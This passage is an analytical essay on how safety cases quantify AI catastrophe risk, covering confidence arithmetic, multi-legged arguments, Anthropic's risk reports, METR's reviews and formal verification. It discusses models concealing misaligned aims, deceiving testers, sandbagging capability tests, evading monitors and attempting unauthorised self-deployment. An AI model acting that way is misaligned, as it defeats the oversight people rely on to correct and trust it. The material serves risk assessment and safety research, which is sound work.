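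Evidence should also change the assessor's confidence in a claim. If an assessor is 90% confident before a test and 92% confident afterwards, little of that confidence comes from the test. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore measure the change, either as the difference between the two confidence levels (two percentage points here) or as the logarithm of their ratio. They set no threshold for how much change is enough.

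Developers who write safety cases for their own products have a motive to overlook defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend appointing critics inside and outside the company to find faults. They mention an outside review that found that a missile defence system could launch by accident.

Critics can help less with dangers that nobody has imagined. If doubts about the monitoring remain, the risk needs to be assessed, but nobody can assess the risk from unknown kinds of attack. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that people could recover from whatever happens. That argument might work for cyberattacks, but it provides little reassurance about extinction or a permanent loss of control.

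### A probability inside the case and a probability about it

A safety case can involve two different probabilities. One is the risk threshold in a numerical tolerance claim, such as "The chance of a cyberattack costing over $1 billion is below 1% a year." This claim is inside the case, and the evidence has to establish the 1%. The other is confidence, the probability that the whole argument is sound, which is outside the case. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence to a weather forecaster's record. If a forecaster's predictions of sunny days come true 19 times out of 20, listeners can be 95% confident in a forecast of sun.

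Bloomfield and Rushby advise anyone who wants to establish a number for a risk to state it in the safety case and argue for it explicitly. Safety cases generally make yes-or-no claims, such as that deploying a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". If a case contains no number, the only one available is the degree of doubt about the case itself, so using the case to show that a risk is below one in a million requires a doubt smaller than one in a million.

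Some industries follow a standard that specifies how much work each level of risk requires, as aviation does for software. Frontier AI has no such standard. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) propose that engineers become as confident in a system as is reasonably possible, but that doesn't specify how much work is enough.

### Seven parts at 99.3%

The argument for the seven-day claim has seven parts: the link from evidence to each of the three smaller claims, a side-claim for each link, and the side-claim about delay. The conclusion needs all seven. Let *p*₁ to *p*₇ be the probabilities that each part holds. The product rule gives

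Pr(claim) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇,

which is right if the parts are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts, *d* = 1 − *p*, and gives a minimum:

Pr(claim) ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*₇).

This minimum holds no matter how the doubts depend on one another. It is exact when no two of the doubts can be true together. When the doubts are independent, it is slightly pessimistic, though Barrett and colleagues mistakenly describe it as exact in that case.

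For illustration, they give the three evidence links probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%. If all four side-claims were certain, the product rule would give 43% and the sum of doubts 30%. To reach 95%, each of the seven parts needs a probability of about 99.3%:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952, and 1 − 7 × 0.007 = 0.951.

Barrett and colleagues expect such confidence to be very hard to justify, especially for claims about the future, such as what executives will do in an emergency. This argument is also only a fragment of a full safety case, and a case with 70 equally doubtful parts would need about 99.93% confidence in each.

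If a total doubt of one in a million is divided equally among the seven parts, each part can have a doubt of about 1.4 in ten million. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that an emergency protocol fails no more often than that would take about 21 million drills without a failure, and the drills would still not reproduce whatever makes a real emergency different.

If the same hidden flaw would undermine all seven parts, their doubts overlap, and the total doubt is less than the sum. But the total is never less than the largest single doubt. If confidence in one part is 99%, the doubt about the whole case is at least 1%, even if the other six parts are mathematical proofs.

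Bloomfield and Rushby put little weight on the absolute figure for a high-level claim. They recommend using the calculation to compare versions of an argument and to decide where to work next, and it does this well. In the example, raising the 60% link to 80% would add 14 percentage points to the product, while making the 90% link certain would add only five.

### Fifty copies of one model

Barrett and colleagues tried getting probabilities for the individual parts from a Delphi panel of 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Each copy took one of 40 roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The panel stopped after five rounds, or earlier if the standard deviation of the answers fell below ten percentage points. Copies whose answers changed least between rounds got the most weight.

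The researchers tested the panel on 100 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel had a better calibration score than the site's human forecasters, who could use more recent news, and it gave less extreme probabilities. The panel was wrong more often when its copies disagreed more, though the evidence was borderline (*p* = 0.053).

This is a reasonable result for ordinary forecasting, but it can't validate the figures a safety case needs. If the panel gave 99.3% to 100 independent claims that each had a 98% probability of being true, there would still be a 13% chance that all 100 turned out true. A panel that avoids extreme probabilities is also poorly suited to a job that requires them. And good calibration doesn't require much knowledge. A forecaster who knew only that 40% of such questions resolve "yes" could answer 40% every time and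 be perfectly calibrated.

The panel then judged eight defeaters from a published template for a cyber-misuse case. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, including 67% for the defeater that developers have incentives not to shut a system down. It gave 19% to the eighth, that models scheme and get around fine-tuning, which is the defeater most closely related to misalignment. If the eight were independent, the chance that none holds would be about 0.03%. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to remove or reduce most of these defeaters in a finished case.

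The researchers ran the whole procedure ten times and count the low standard deviations, four to seven percentage points, in its favour. Consistency is useful when human assessors vary a great deal. But 50 copies of one model have the same blind spots, so all ten runs will repeat any error the copies share.

### Networks, belief functions and counting

Other methods of combining confidence try to account for dependence or ignorance more directly. In a Bayesian network, an analyst draws each claim and piece of evidence as a node, links it to whatever it depends on, and gives its probability for every combination of its inputs. If someone then discovers that a test rig was faulty, confidence falls in every claim that relied on the rig. The drawback is that experts have to supply many probabilities, such as 1,024 for a claim with ten yes-or-no inputs.

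Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some belief uncommitted. An engineer might assign 60% to "the alarm works" and 10% to "it doesn't", and leave 30% uncommitted, so the support for the alarm lies between 60% and 90%. This records ignorance better than a single figure would. But the usual rule for combining two sources discards every combination in which they contradict each other. Suppose one inspector is 99% sure that a boiler's seal is faulty, another is 99% sure that the pump is faulty, and each gives the remaining 1% to the valve. The valve is the only fault both consider possible, so the rule assigns it 100%, although both inspectors thought it very unlikely. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an example of this kind in 1979.

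Baconian counting doesn't use probabilities. The assessor lists the reasons for doubt, called defeaters, and reports how many the developer has removed, such as eight out of ten. This makes progress visible, but a trivial doubt counts as much as a fatal one, and a team that looks for fewer doubts can get a perfect score more easily. Barrett and colleagues also leave open whether refuting a defeater should raise confidence above where it was before the doubt was raised or only restore it to that level.

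Two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, examined published techniques for quantifying confidence. According to Barrett and colleagues, they found that proponents rarely test their methods by experiment or against historical cases, and usually just give a worked example with a plausible answer. Graydon and Holloway showed that the techniques can also give implausible answers, and concluded that they need more validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system. Practitioners seem to agree. Of 19 interviewed, 13 took a negative view of quantitative methods, and only one, who had used Bayesian networks, took a positive view.

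Bloomfield and Rushby expect Assurance 2.0 to avoid this criticism because they calculate conservative probabilities, and only for cases that assessors have already judged sound. These precautions should prevent some absurd results, but they don't show that cases rated at 95% are right 95% of the time. Showing that would require a large collection of rated cases with known outcomes.

### A second line of argument

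All seven parts of the cyber example have to hold, so each extra part lowers confidence. Engineers can also build a *multi-legged* argument, in which two or more separate lines of reasoning would each be enough to support the same claim. For safety software in nuclear plants, British regulators ask for evidence that the developers followed good practice and for independent checks of the finished product.

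Suppose each of two legs has a 10% chance of failing to establish the claim. If the failures are independent, both legs fail only 1% of the time. With a doubt of one in 1,000 for each leg, the chance that both fail would be one in a million. That level of doubt per leg looks far more achievable than 1.4 in ten million for each of seven parts.

The calculation changes if the legs share an assumption. Let *s* be the probability that the shared assumption is false, in which case both legs fail, and let *u* be the probability that a leg fails for its own reasons when the assumption is true. Then

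Pr(both fail) = *s* + (1 − *s*) × *u*².

| Shared part of each leg's 10% doubt | Doubt after two legs |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 1 percentage point | 1.8% |
| 5 percentage points | 5.3% |
| All of it | 10% |

If five percentage points of the doubt come from an assumption both legs share, the second leg roughly halves the doubt, but a hundred more legs with the same assumption would not reduce it below 5%. For two legs, each with a doubt of one in 1,000, to reach a combined doubt of one in a million, the shared doubt has to be well below one in a million, and nobody can estimate that from experience. An aircraft with two actuators has the same problem when contaminated hydraulic fluid can disable both.

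Littlewood and another colleague, David Wright, modelled this in 2007 for a safety system with one leg based on testing and another on verification. In a fairly plausible example, adding the second leg cut the doubt to a third. They also found cases in which a second leg that fully supported the claim lowered overall confidence. This could happen, for example, if two perfect results seemed suspicious and so raised the estimated probability of a fault in shared equipment.

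For misalignment, the most worrying shared assumption is that a model doesn't conceal its behaviour. Behavioural tests depend on it, and so does experience with earlier models, if they could also have concealed their behaviour. Evidence from a model's internal workings would make a better second leg of a safety argument than more behavioural tests, because it depends less on this assumption.

### What developers publish

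Anthropic's recent risk reports state the remaining risk from misalignment in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 reached nearly the same conclusion. It drew on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, an alignment assessment, and an argument that the model could not have undermined that assessment. In April, Anthropic called the risk from its next major model, Mythos Preview, "very low, but higher than for previous models".

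Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its risk estimate from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic kept the new rating in September for the models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and in November for Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August document, sets out a chain of eight claims about misalignment, worded much like its overall rating. One claim is that "threat modeling is sufficient", which does the job of a side-claim: the conclusion depends on the company having thought of all the important routes to disaster. Another is that severe misalignment across a wide range of situations, if nobody has detected it, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this:

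- Experience with earlier models makes it "unlikely".
- Experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment make it "somewhat unlikely".
- The specific training these models received makes it "somewhat unlikely".
- The alignment assessment makes it "unlikely".

This is a multi-legged argument, and the step from "unlikely" to "very unlikely" depends on how independent the legs are. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "unlikely" means a leg has a 20% chance of failing and "somewhat unlikely" means 35%. If the legs are independent, all four fail together about 0.5% of the time. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, they fail together slightly more than 10% of the time. A model that was very good at hiding its aims could undermine at least the first and last legs. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that its models may have stronger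 covert abilities than it believes. The report also includes a review of the assessment written by Claude, Anthropic's own model, but this review is hard to count as independent evidence about Claude.

#### What outside reviewers could check

The evaluator METR has reviewed several of these documents, often accepting the conclusion but criticising the argument. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said that several supporting claims were weak without more analysis and experiments, and that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A few weeks without a major incident are weak evidence for any claim about a rare catastrophe.

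In May, METR (2026) reviewed a different part of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger of AI automating research and development. It again agreed that the risk was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. These judgments are consistent because a reviewer can believe a claim for reasons that aren't in the developer's argument, so METR's agreement shouldn't count as confidence in the safety case.

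Reviewers' access has varied. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

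METR had much more access when it studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

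METR has also run a pilot assessment covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to an automated summary at URIBurner (2026), its main finding was that in February and March 2026, AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small unauthorised deployment of themselves, but not to make it very robust. Monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios. The pilot left out subtler ways AI could undermine human control, so its finding would cover only part of the risk even if it were expressed as a number.

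### Comparing "very low" with a limit

The words in these reports have no agreed numerical meaning. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does define its terms, using "very unlikely" for a probability of at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely", its lowest category, for at most 1%. Even "exceptionally unlikely" could therefore describe an annual risk that meets Stuart Russell's limit of one in 100 million or one that exceeds it a millionfold. "Not negligible" may be more informative, because a company that used it and regarded one in 100 million as negligible would be placing the risk above Russell's limit.

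Anthropic's ratings also lack exposure units. They concern actions that make a later catastrophe more likely, such as sabotaging safety research, and the catastrophe might come years afterwards. Each rating covers one company's models up to a particular date, whereas Russell's limit covers all AI systems over a year. The August report stops at July 15, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers quite a long gap at the present pace.

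A developer's verbal risk ratings can still be compared with one another. "Higher than for previous models" clearly gives the direction of change, which would be useful even if nobody could estimate the level of risk. But the comparison is only as good as the judgement behind it. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the ratings "a function of vibes" because the company gathers a great deal of data and then decides how it feels about them. He also says that this usually leads to good decisions, and tentatively agrees that misalignment risk remains low.

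The change from "very low" to "low" is also ambiguous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes it to "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had also said in August that the evidence could plausibly still support "very low". A tolerance claim has separate numbers for the estimated risk and the confidence in that estimate. Anthropic's scale uses one word for both, so readers can't tell how much of the change came from a higher risk estimate and how much from lower confidence.

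## Why a flawed argument limits how small a credible estimate can be

Suppose an AI developer replaced "very low" with a number, and published a careful argument that its next model has a one in a billion chance of causing a catastrophe. A reader who found no mistake in the argument still shouldn't adopt that figure. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument like this gives the probability of catastrophe only on the condition that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

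P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

The developer has estimated only P(X|A). In Ord and colleagues' example, the reader thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second term is then one in a million, which brings the total to about one in a million, a thousand times the published figure. If the developer cut its figure to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million, because nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

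The same doubts would barely affect a large estimate, moving a published 10% to about 9.99%. A published risk of one in a billion can be too high by at most one in a billion, but it can be too low by far more. The objection that a flaw could just as easily mean a lower true risk is therefore fair for a 10% estimate, but not for one that small.

Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers to estimate how often papers are flawed. In a large biomedical database, journals had retracted about six papers in 100,000. Under one statistical model, the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so these rates probably understate how often papers are flawed. A safety argument that hostile experts have read closely should be less likely to contain a flaw than an average paper, but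 one in 1,000 is not a pessimistic guess for the chance that it does.

The reasoning also applies to *Probing the Improbable* itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that readers should take published figures at face value, the other 10% is enough to raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues ask whether the background theory is adequate (T), whether the model built from it is adequate (M), and whether the calculations are correct (C). They treat mistakes in calculation as independent of the other two, so that

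P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C).

A calculation error destroyed NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. Lockheed Martin's software used imperial units where NASA's expected metric ones. Ord and colleagues suggest a chance of about one in 1,000 of a mistake in each simple calculation. They start from the rate at which hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug, 1% to 2%, and assume that risk analysts are more careful, though not by many orders of magnitude.

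Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, is an example of a model error. The designers expected a yield of four to eight megatons and got 15, mostly because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. They made this error even though they were among the best physicists in the world, understood the relevant physics, and knew that the stakes were high. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

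Ord and colleagues' example of an error of theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age. Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat out of the Earth that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Ord and colleagues attribute the mistake to radioactive heating, which nobody knew about when Kelvin began. Later geophysicists have put more of the blame on his assumption that heat moves through the Earth's interior as it does through a solid block. Kelvin's former assistant John Perry challenged that assumption in 1895. If the later geophysicists are right, this was largely a model error, which Perry had spotted.

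### Colliders and the end of the world

Particle colliders are a good test of the formula because physicists have argued in detail that colliders can't destroy the Earth. Some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, near New York, might create a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. The main argument against this was that cosmic rays cause equally violent collisions all over the universe and haven't destroyed the Moon or the stars. A 1999 analysis used this argument to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation.

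That analysis takes about 30 steps. If each has a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. The argument did have a flaw that experts had missed. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody could have observed the Earth's destruction, so its survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected for this and still got a risk below one in a trillion per year.

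The safety debate over the Large Hadron Collider was mostly about black holes. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, recounts how the safety argument kept changing. In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might. In 2003 a group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, replied that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, a process that no experiment has confirmed. The next year a pioneer of that theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned more work. Two confident arguments had been contradicted or questioned within about five years, which makes it hard to justify putting P(not A), the probability that such an argument is flawed, as low as one in 10,000.

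The new work, published in 2008, gave three layers of argument. Several theories predict that the black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep their electric charge, and the Earth would long ago have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If they were both stable and neutral, either they would grow too slowly to matter, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

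Ord and colleagues admired this structure but did not think it settled the question. Suppose society would accept an expected 1,000 deaths from the experiment. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, P(X|not A) × P(not A) must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the chance of a flaw is only one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought assuming such a low figure was too bold without a separate argument for it.

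A physicist could reply that most flaws in a safety report leave the world as safe as it was before, as in the strangelet case. That is a good reply, but someone has to argue for it and defend a number. CERN preferred to avoid numbers, and its chief scientist told a reporter that officials had instructions to say the probability was zero. A proof that disaster is impossible sets P(X|A) to zero in the formula but doesn't change the second term.

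Johnson adds that it was hard to find disinterested experts, since about half the world's particle physicists did research at CERN. He also describes a magnet that burst during a test in 2007 because of a simple imbalance of forces that four engineering reviews had missed. The collider has since run for years and damaged only its own parts. Its safety argument reached the right conclusion, but that doesn't mean the earlier doubts were unreasonable.

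### The worst case for an expert's claim

Reliability engineers have derived a similar limit. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who doubts a bound *y* with probability *x*. The expert is 1 − *x* confident that a system's probability of failure is at most *y*, and will say nothing more. In the worst case, the system fails with probability exactly *y* if the expert is right, and fails every time if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then

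*y*(1 − *x*) + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

This is Ord and colleagues' formula with P(X|not A) set to 1.

Bishop and colleagues wanted to test a kind of reasoning they had met in practice, including in the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear plant. The plant's main protection software was supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators accepted one in 1,000 instead, partly because a simpler hardware system stood behind the software. At one stage the argument seemed to be that reasonable confidence in the one-in-10,000 figure made it safe to treat one in 1,000 as certain.

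To justify one in 1,000 in this way, the expert needs

*x* = (0.001 − 0.0001) ÷ (1 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.0009,

or 99.91% confidence in one in 10,000. That is far more than "reasonable confidence", and the requirement grows with the ambition of the claim.

| Failure probability to justify | Stricter claim in support | Confidence needed in the stricter claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% |
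| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 99.99991% |
| 1 in 100 million (Stuart Russell's annual limit) | 1 in a billion | 99.9999991% |

Making the stricter claim even stricter barely lowers the worst-case probability of failure. If an expert is 99% confident that a system is perfect, that probability is still one in 100.

The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that if the expert is wrong, the system fails every time, which a few successful runs would rule out. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that a protection system fails at most once in 2,000 demands. Before any testing, the worst-case probability of failure per demand is about one in 95. Bishop and colleagues find that it falls to about one in 1,750 after 50 demands without a failure.

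Relying on successful trials works well for a reactor, but much less well for AI. After *n* successful trials, the expert's doubt, *x*, adds at most about *x* ÷ (2.7*n*) to the probability of failure. If the doubt is 1%, it takes about 370,000 successful trials to bring this addition below one in 100 million. If a trial is one year of operating the world's AI systems, the systems and their uses would have to stay the same for 370,000 years.

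### Compton's three in a million

The best-known estimate of this kind is probably the "three in a million" chance that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) traces it to a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, based on a conversation with the physicist Arthur Compton, who had led one of the wartime laboratories. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was "slightly less". She gave no other figure for the risk itself, so three in a million was Compton's risk threshold, at least as Buck remembered it 14 years after the test.

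In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, cited the number in a letter warning that a nuclear explosion might still destroy the planet. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, replied that there had never been any such probability and that ignition was "simply impossible". Bethe had earlier been a little more cautious, telling a Senate committee that it "seems extremely unlikely", according to Time.

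Published versions of this estimate, the best known in the field, differ by a factor of 90, apparently through copying errors. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, nine times smaller than Buck's figure. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives three in 100,000, ten times larger than Buck's.

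The physical argument that the atmosphere would not ignite was stronger than the numerical estimate of the risk. A 1946 report quoted by Yiu concluded that burning air would always lose energy faster than it produced it. The report still recommended further work, because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence thin. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) compares that calculation with Castle Bravo, and is glad that the physicists' mistake was about the lithium reaction and not the nitrogen calculation. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the 1946 report deliberately exaggerated every danger, while Bravo's designers were only trying to predict a yield. Even so, it is hard to believe that anyone in 1945 could have known that the chance of a mistake was below three in a million.

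#### A Compton constant for AI

Tegmark, who helped find the gap in the strangelet argument, wants AI companies to make a similar calculation before they release a superintelligent system. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) quotes him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'." He calls the probability of losing control of such a system the Compton constant. He hopes that if several companies agreed on a value for it, governments would have the political will for global safety rules.

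*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, which Tegmark co-wrote, takes a first step toward such an estimate. Engels and colleagues had stronger AI models try to outwit weaker ones in four games, including one about hiding malicious code. They estimated that a much weaker overseer would succeed between 9.4% and 51.7% of the time, depending on the game. They describe the games as simplified, and they told the models to be deceptive instead of studying deception that arose by itself. The Guardian reports that Tegmark himself puts the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%.

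An estimate that large can survive serious doubts about the argument. Suppose a reader thinks Tegmark's reasoning is as likely to be flawed as not, and would put the risk at 5% if it is. The total is

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 5% = 47.5%.

That is still far too high for almost anyone. But if a company calculated one in 100 million, even a small doubt about its method would far outweigh that figure. Compton constants could therefore give good reason not to build a system long before they could show that one is safe.

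A Compton constant also covers only one attempt to control a new system. Engels and colleagues show that the chance of keeping control throughout shrinks with each further attempt. With one attempt a year and a 1% chance of failure each time, the chance of keeping control throughout falls to one half after 69 years.

### What a formal proof covers

Even an argument that rests on a mathematical proof can be flawed, but having a computer check every step of the proof nearly eliminates errors of calculation. On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math announced, in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem*, a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math says that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, finished the work in 24 days and found errors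 in the published arguments, most of them minor.

Mathematicians had announced in the early 1980s that this proof was complete, but one part had a serious gap that took until 2004 to fill. The theorem was true throughout, so the argument was flawed but its conclusion was correct, as with the strangelets.

In pure mathematics, little doubt remains once a computer has checked a proof, provided that the definitions match what mathematicians meant. A proof about an AI system relies on a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate. Suppose an assessor puts the chance of an error at one in 10,000 for the theory, one in 1,000 for the model and one in 1,000 for the calculations. The chance of at least one error is then about 0.21%. Perfect checking would rule out errors in the calculations but leave a chance of about 0.11%, so the smallest credible risk estimate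 would fall by only about half.

Ordinary software provides some evidence of where the remaining errors lie. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three systems for coordinating networked computers, all with machine-checked proofs, and found 16 bugs. The proofs had worked very well where they applied, since none of the bugs was in the protocols they covered. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the assumptions about surrounding software, and users would still have encountered them.

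Formal guarantees for AI depend on similar assumptions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method of overseeing AI agents with a mathematical guarantee on how often they break the rules. The main theorem assumes that the overseer learns after each step exactly how much harm was done. According to the paper, in many realistic settings this information arrives rarely or comes from a judge that can be wrong.

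Proof can still change what an expert can claim. Bishop and colleagues think experts find it easier to believe that a system has no faults than that it has faults which almost never matter. A simple design and formal verification can support the belief that there are no faults. If the expert gives perfection even a modest probability, a long enough run of successes can support an arbitrarily strict claim. This approach suits a small program with a simple job, but nobody can yet say what it would mean for a large neural network to be free of faults.

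#### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan for using proofs is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Russell, Tegmark and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. It proposes three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. If certainty isn't possible, the verifier could prove an upper limit on the probability of harm, which is the kind of number a tolerance claim needs.

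Critics doubt the world model most. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to symbols, and that they can't give strong guarantees about the physical world because nobody has accurate enough models of bodies or societies, or complete enough measurements. To prove that an AI system will not help cause a pandemic, one would need to model viruses, laboratories and the people who work in them. The specification is also difficult, because someone has to define "harm" or "loss of control" precisely enough for a theorem.

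A capable AI system could also make errors in the model matter more. Suppose the verifier wrongly approves one harmful plan in a million. A system that proposed plans at random would rarely find such a plan, but one that searched a billion harmful plans for any that would pass could find about a thousand.

Supporters may answer that an imperfect world model is acceptable, because it can include wide margins of uncertainty and engineers can switch to a simple backup system when events depart from its predictions. They are also right that a written model is easier to inspect than the inside of a neural network, since critics can point to the assumption they reject. The approach looks strongest for narrow jobs, such as proving that the software on a DNA synthesis machine will never make a sequence on a banned list. The world model there is small, although someone still has to get the list right.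 For a general-purpose system working across the whole economy, the chance that the world model is wrong would be many times larger than a verified bound of one in a billion.

### Shrinking the second term

Ord and colleagues think this limit can be lowered. The second term of the formula is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is, so an assessor can shrink the term by reducing either one.

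Independent arguments reduce the first of these, as separate legs do in a safety case. The layers of the black-hole argument help because the age of a star doesn't depend on whether Hawking radiation exists. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculations independently, and having a team of critics challenge the team that makes the safety argument.

For AI, the arguments would have to rely on different facts. One might show from a model's internal workings that it has no dangerous aims, another that it lacks the abilities to take control, and a third that people could stop it and recover if it tried. These arguments could still share the assumption that the model isn't hiding anything, since a model that concealed its aims might also do badly on purpose in tests of its abilities. Physicists didn't have this problem with white dwarfs, which behave the same whether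 or not they are observed. An argument from physical limits, such as the lack of a network connection, would be more independent, but it would not apply to the models that companies sell online.

Even if an argument is flawed, the probability of catastrophe may be tiny. Some critics worried that Ord and colleagues' reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove beyond all doubt that it is harmless. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to end the world, and that *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so. AI is different, because leading researchers routinely put the odds of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or sometimes far higher, according to Axios.

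Estimates like these give a rough value for P(X|not A), since a reader who discards a safety argument is left with whatever they believed without it. An argument with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed can then lower a reader's estimate by a factor of at most 1,000. The table shows how small the chance of a flaw must be to meet Russell's limit, even if a sound argument would prove that the risk is zero.

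| Annual risk without the safety argument | Largest doubt that still meets one in 100 million |
|---|---|
| 1% (10% spread over a decade) | 1 in a million |
| 0.07% (expert panel, 2026) | 1 in 70,000 |
| 0.0016% (sceptical forecasters, 2023) | 1 in 1,600 |

The comparison is loose because the forecasts behind these figures define the harm in different ways. Still, it shows that a sceptic could reach the limit with an argument as good as people might conceivably produce, but a worried reader could not. Which of them has the right starting point cannot be determined from the argument itself.

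Even the sceptic's figure may be too optimistic, because it assumes that a flaw in the argument would not itself be evidence of danger. A mistake in one of the 30 steps about strangelets would not have made strangelets more likely to exist. But a safety argument for an AI model might fail because the model had deceived its testers, and such a model is much more likely than most to cause a catastrophe. To show that P(X|not A) is small, a developer would need evidence that still holds if the model is deceptive. For a weak model, the best such evidence is that it could not do much harm even if it tried, but developers lose that evidence as their models become more capable.

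## What a risk threshold can do with uncertain estimates

A risk threshold can settle whether a risk is acceptable even when estimates of it differ widely. Most of the forecasts collected since 2022 put the probability of an AI catastrophe this century between about 0.1% and 20%. Suppose a government sets a limit of one in a million for the century, covering all AI systems together. Even the lowest of these forecasts is a thousand times that limit, so AI exceeds it whichever forecast is right. If the limit is 1%, the lowest forecast is a tenth of the limit and the highest is 20 times the limit, so the government can't tell whether AI exceeds it.

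The exposure unit still matters, because a limit of one in a million *a year* allows a cumulative risk of about 75 in a million by 2100. The lowest forecast is only 13 times that.

### What each verdict needs

A critic can refute the claim that the risk is below the threshold by identifying one credible route to catastrophe whose probability exceeds it. A developer defending the claim has to account for every route, including any that nobody has thought of. An overlooked route can only add to the risk, so it can overturn a conclusion that the risk is below the threshold but not a conclusion that it is above.

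Bayes' rule shows how strong evidence must be to move a forecast across the 1% limit. Lowering the 20% forecast below 1% takes evidence that is about 25 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. Raising the 0.1% forecast above 1% takes evidence that is about ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if none is. Lowering the 20% forecast below the limit of one in a million would take evidence about 250,000 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming.

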